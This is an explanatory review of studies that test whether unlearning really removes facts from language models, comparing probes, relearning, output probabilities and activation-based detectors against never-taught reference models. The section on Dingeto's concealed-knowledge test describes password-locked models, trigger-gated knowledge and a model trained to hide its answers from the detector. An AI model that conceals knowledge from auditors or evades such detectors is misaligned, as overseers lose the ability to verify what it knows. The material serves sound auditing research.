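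The two tests can give different results because a probe detects simple patterns in the activations, while relearning depends on the weights that produce them. RMU might scramble the activations so thoroughly that no simple classifier can find a city in them, yet leave most of the weights close to the values that encoded the city. A little training could then undo the scrambling and restore many cities together. Kaleem suggests a similar explanation but did not test it.

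The disagreement is clearer for RMU than for NPO. NPO's relearning AUROC of 0.58 to 0.61 is not far above the level that Kaleem treats as no separation in the test of answers. NPO's relearning scores look much stronger, at 0.70 to 0.84, on a scale where 0 is the never-taught model and 1 is the model that knows the facts, but that scale is unstable when its two ends are close together. RMU scored 3.2 on it, apparently relearning faster than the model that already knew the facts, perhaps because a model that already answers everything correctly has little room to improve. Kaleem ran the relearning test on only one never-taught model, so nobody knows how much its results vary by chance, and the RMU result comes from a single run.

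Even so, the RMU result is a good reason not to treat chance-level probe accuracy as proof that the knowledge was removed. The logit lens also showed a partial trace of the cities in that model's middle layers, where the probes detected nothing.

Some internal measures failed altogether, including the distance that activations move, which is a poor guide to what they still encode. Kaleem had previously used a rule that counted a change as specific to the forgotten people if activations for those people moved at least 1.5 times as far as activations for the controls. In GPT-2, the rule rejected an erasure method that provably removes all the information a linear probe could use. In Qwen3, it accepted one of the suppressed versions, even though that version's lower 27 layers had not changed.

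### When an answer is too unlikely

One test flagged every unlearned model using only output probabilities. Kaleem compared the probability each model gave to the correct city with that of the never-taught version. In every case, the unlearned model gave the correct city a far lower probability than the never-taught version did, with AUROCs of 0.10 to 0.17.

Kaleem reports these probabilities in *nats*, a logarithmic unit in which a decrease of 1 divides the probability by about 2.7. The never-taught GPT-2 averaged −9 nats for the correct city, or about 1 in 8,000. After NPO, the average in one run was −33 nats, or about 1 in 200 trillion.

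A model that never learned where someone was born should not give the true city an unusually low probability. In the Saturn example, a model with no knowledge of Titan might give each planet roughly the same probability. If another model gives Saturn a millionth of that probability, its training has probably pushed the answer down. If only Saturn's probability is this low, anyone could find the right answer by looking for the least likely planet. The fact would then still be in the weights by Deeb and Roger's strict definition of removal, even though the model never states it.

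Kaleem compares the correct city's likelihood across models, but not with that of the other eleven cities for the same person, so unlearning may have made all twelve less likely. Part of the fall was certainly general damage. In one NPO run on GPT-2, the correct answer's log-probability fell 23.7 nats below the never-taught level, but answers about the control people also fell by 15.9 nats, leaving only 7.8 nats specific to the forgotten people. With RMU on Qwen3, the total fall was 7.8 nats, and nearly all of it was specific to the forgotten people.

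Refusal training further complicates the test, because a model that puts most of its probability on starting with an apology gives every planet a low probability, whether or not it has learned the answer. A low probability for Saturn is therefore informative only if it is low compared with the probabilities for the other planets, or with Saturn's probability in a reference model that refuses in the same way.

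Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, also compared unlearned models with versions retrained without the unwanted facts. They used invented facts and 45 combinations of model and random seed. Models unlearned with methods that simply suppress answers, including NPO, assigned the facts much lower probability than the retrained versions did, which supports Kaleem's finding.

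Kaleem cites a different result from Yang and Yeung as the parallel, a gap of 2.82 nats below the never-taught level, but that gap is in the opposite direction. Yang and Yeung measured the surprisal of the correct answer, which is lower when the model gives that answer a higher probability. These models had matched the retrained version on the wordings used in training, but reworded questions showed that they still had some of the knowledge. An answer's probability can therefore be suspicious if it is either higher or lower than in a never-taught model.

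If a model answers no better than one that was never taught the facts, that doesn't prove the facts are absent either. Yang and Yeung took models that still had all the facts and lowered the score of the correct answer by a fixed amount. In 12 of the 45 cases, the altered model was close enough to the retrained version to pass every test based on outputs. They note that such a model would relearn the facts instantly.

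### How far the anchor study applies

Kaleem's models are tiny by current standards, and each fact is a single word about an invented person. A real technical subject involves many connected facts, and a large model may store them differently. The suppressed versions also hide knowledge in only one way, which leaves the lower layers unchanged. An edit that changed every layer might be harder for the same tests to detect.

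The models also learned the facts through fine-tuning, which Deeb and Roger suspect stores them more superficially than pretraining does. Kaleem's never-taught model had ordinary pretraining and lacked only 48 arbitrary facts, whereas a model trained on filtered data may never have seen most of the text on a subject, including the words and background ideas that connect its facts. Kaleem's study shows that a test can distinguish hidden facts from missing ones, but not that the same scores would separate them in a model trained on filtered data.

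### What counts as erased

Researchers also disagree about what an unlearning method has to achieve. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) distinguishes removing the influence of training data from suppressing unwanted outputs, and warns that treating them as interchangeable causes confusion. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes three levels of unlearning. At the first, a model no longer gives the unwanted answers to ordinary prompts. At the second, its internal representation of the knowledge is weaker but may still be partly recoverable. At the third, nobody can recover the knowledge even with full access to the weights.

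*Position* (2026) argues that researchers overuse the term "machine unlearning". It judges unlearning by comparing the edited model with one trained without the unwanted data. Making an answer less likely, replacing it or teaching the model to refuse does not count as unlearning by this standard, because none of these methods aims to reproduce a model trained without that data.

Three other papers from 2026 propose ways of finding hidden knowledge, and each uses its own idea of erasure.

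| Paper | Evidence that knowledge is gone | Comparison for not knowing |
|---|---|---|
| *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* | Prompts, passwords and triggers do not bring it back | Questions the same model can't answer |
| *The Geometry of Ignorance* | Activations no longer form a coherent pattern | Questions about invented authors |
| *Do LLMs Really Forget?* | Neither outputs nor activations reveal it | No never-taught model |

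None of the three tested a model whose developer had filtered the subject out of its pretraining data.

### Reading concealed answers

*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) adapted a forensic method in which examiners show a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible false ones and look for a stronger reaction to the true one. Dingeto gave models multiple-choice questions and recorded their activations at the end of each option. For questions a model answered correctly, Dingeto averaged the difference between its activations on the right option and on the wrong ones to get a direction in activation space. On a new question, the option whose activations lie furthest along that direction is the one the model appears to recognise as correct.

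When Dingeto instructed eight models to answer falsely, the method found the right option 70% to 87% of the time. On questions whose answers the models did not know, it found the right option 28% to 40% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The method also worked on models that other researchers had trained to hide answers, but not on most models that had undergone unlearning.

| Model and treatment | Right option found before treatment | After treatment |
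|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, answers locked behind a password | Not given | 93% |
| Gemma 2 9B, circuit breaking | Not given | 90% |
| Gemma 2 9B, RMU | 85% | 39% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RMU | 85% | 36% |
| Zephyr 7B, RMU | 91% | 46% |

Dingeto counts knowledge as concealed if a prompt, password or trigger can bring it back without changing the weights, and as erased if none can. Under this definition, RMU erases knowledge. The definition is stricter than checking only whether a model answers ordinary questions, but looser than Deeb and Roger's, because Dingeto accepts that light fine-tuning may bring back some of the erased knowledge.

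In an audit of filtered data, as with ordinary answers, finding knowledge would be more informative than finding none. Dingeto says the method can't tell erased knowledge from knowledge a model never had.

The method can also fail to detect knowledge that a model still has. Dingeto trained one model to hide its answers from both the user and the method. The model answered 71% of questions correctly when given a trigger, but without the trigger the method found the right option only 34% of the time, close to the 31% for questions the model lacked the information to answer.

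### The geometry of activations

Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, look for a pattern across many questions instead of a particular answer. They take a question about Harry Potter, replace the original name with an invented one such as "Alex Ryden", and subtract the activations for the altered question from those for the original. The difference should reflect what the model associates with the original name. Differences from many questions should point in similar directions if the model knows the subject and scatter if it doesn't.

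In ten models, the differences were more consistent for Harry Potter than for authors invented for an unlearning benchmark called TOFU. But the two sets of questions differ in more than whether the model knows the answers. The Harry Potter questions are about one fictional world, while the researchers drew the TOFU questions at random from a collection about 200 authors. The differences for the TOFU questions might therefore be less consistent even in a model that knew every author well.

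The size of the effect also depends heavily on the set-up. With their best measure, Peleg and colleagues report a gap of 21.5 standard deviations between the subjects when they choose the most favourable layer, and 1.65 at a fixed depth. In a separate check of how they grouped the questions, the gap at the same group size is 0.49, which is small enough that it could easily be chance.

Peleg and colleagues treat a disrupted pattern as evidence that a method has removed knowledge, and an intact one as a sign of suppression, but they set no cut-off for erasure. In one Llama 3 model, unlearning eliminated the unwanted answers but left two of the main measures almost unchanged. RMU altered the pattern more but did not erase it.

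However, more scatter did not always mean that the knowledge was harder to recover. When the researchers put examples in the prompt, models with more scattered activations recovered less knowledge. When they used steering, models that scored higher on a different measure of scatter recovered more. Peleg and colleagues suggest that the two methods use different features of the activations, but they have not tested this. Until someone does, an auditor can't conclude much from scattered activations.

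### Hidden-state leakage

In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) consider information erased by an unlearning method only if nobody can recover it from either the model's outputs or its hidden states, meaning the activations at each layer.

They begin with a proof that outputs can reveal almost nothing while the hidden states keep the information. Under the proof's assumptions, the information about a sensitive answer in the output has an upper limit:

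I(S; Z | C) ≤ ε² × Var(μ)

Here S is the sensitive answer, Z is the next token and C is the text so far. Var(μ) measures how much the answer shifts the activations along some direction, and ε measures how strongly the model's final step responds to that direction. If ε is zero, the output contains no information about the answer, even if the activations encode it clearly. The proof shows that such a model is possible, but it doesn't show that any particular unlearning method produces one.

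To test real methods, the researchers trained a decoder on each layer to write out answers from the activations. They trained the decoders on 80% of the unwanted questions and tested them on the rest. In one case, a news story gave 2005 as the year of a party. An unlearned model answered 2004, but a decoder near its last layer gave 2005.

Reisizadeh and colleagues' findings on RMU conflict with Dingeto's, although both studies applied the method to Zephyr 7B. Dingeto's measurement of the model's knowledge fell from 91% to 46%, and earlier researchers using linear probes had also found little knowledge left. Reisizadeh and colleagues' decoders recovered more hazardous biology knowledge from the RMU model than its low multiple-choice score would suggest. They argue that an edit can disrupt the model's choice between four options while leaving enough information to write an answer.

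That is plausible, but a decoder is also more capable than a simple probe, so some of its output may come from its own training. It was trained on 80% of the answers and may have learned from them what correct answers usually look like. Another language model also scored its biology answers on a scale that allowed partial credit. Running the same decoder on a model that never learned the subject would show how much of the score this explains. Reisizadeh and colleagues report no such comparison, so their results are better evidence that unlearning methods leave some knowledge in the model than of how much remains.

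### Why the comparison needs a reference model

A model that never learned a subject is a better baseline for ignorance than a set of questions the model can't answer. Yang and Yeung found this with the invented authors in TOFU, using a model trained on most of the collection but not on the authors it was meant to forget. The correct answers about those authors had a surprisal of only 0.5 to 2 nats, because the model could infer much of them from the style of the other answers. Answers to entirely new questions had a surprisal of about 8 nats. An auditor who used the new questions as the baseline would have wrongly concluded that the model had been trained on the missing authors.

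The same problem can arise with real facts. *Under the Influence* (2026) tested whether models trained with and without the text supporting a set of facts ranked the right answers first. In one comparison, the full model learned only 52 facts that the filtered one did not, and in another 261. The filtered model did better on some kinds of fact. A model can therefore rank the right answer first without having seen the text that supports it, and only the matched model shows how often that happens.

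A reference model's results also vary by chance. When Yang and Yeung retrained the same reference several times, the results for individual facts typically differed by up to 0.93 nats, and by up to 2.92 nats in the most variable family of models. An auditor with only one reference could mistake a difference of that size for leftover knowledge or suppression.

Peleg and colleagues consider a reference model trained from scratch impractically expensive. For hazardous biology, though, O'Brien and colleagues have published matched filtered and unfiltered models, along with copies saved before the final stage of training and unfiltered versions with circuit breaking. Researchers could use these models to check whether an internal test detects a real gap left by filtering. A company could not use them as the reference for its own model, which would differ in size, training text and everything the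 company did afterwards.
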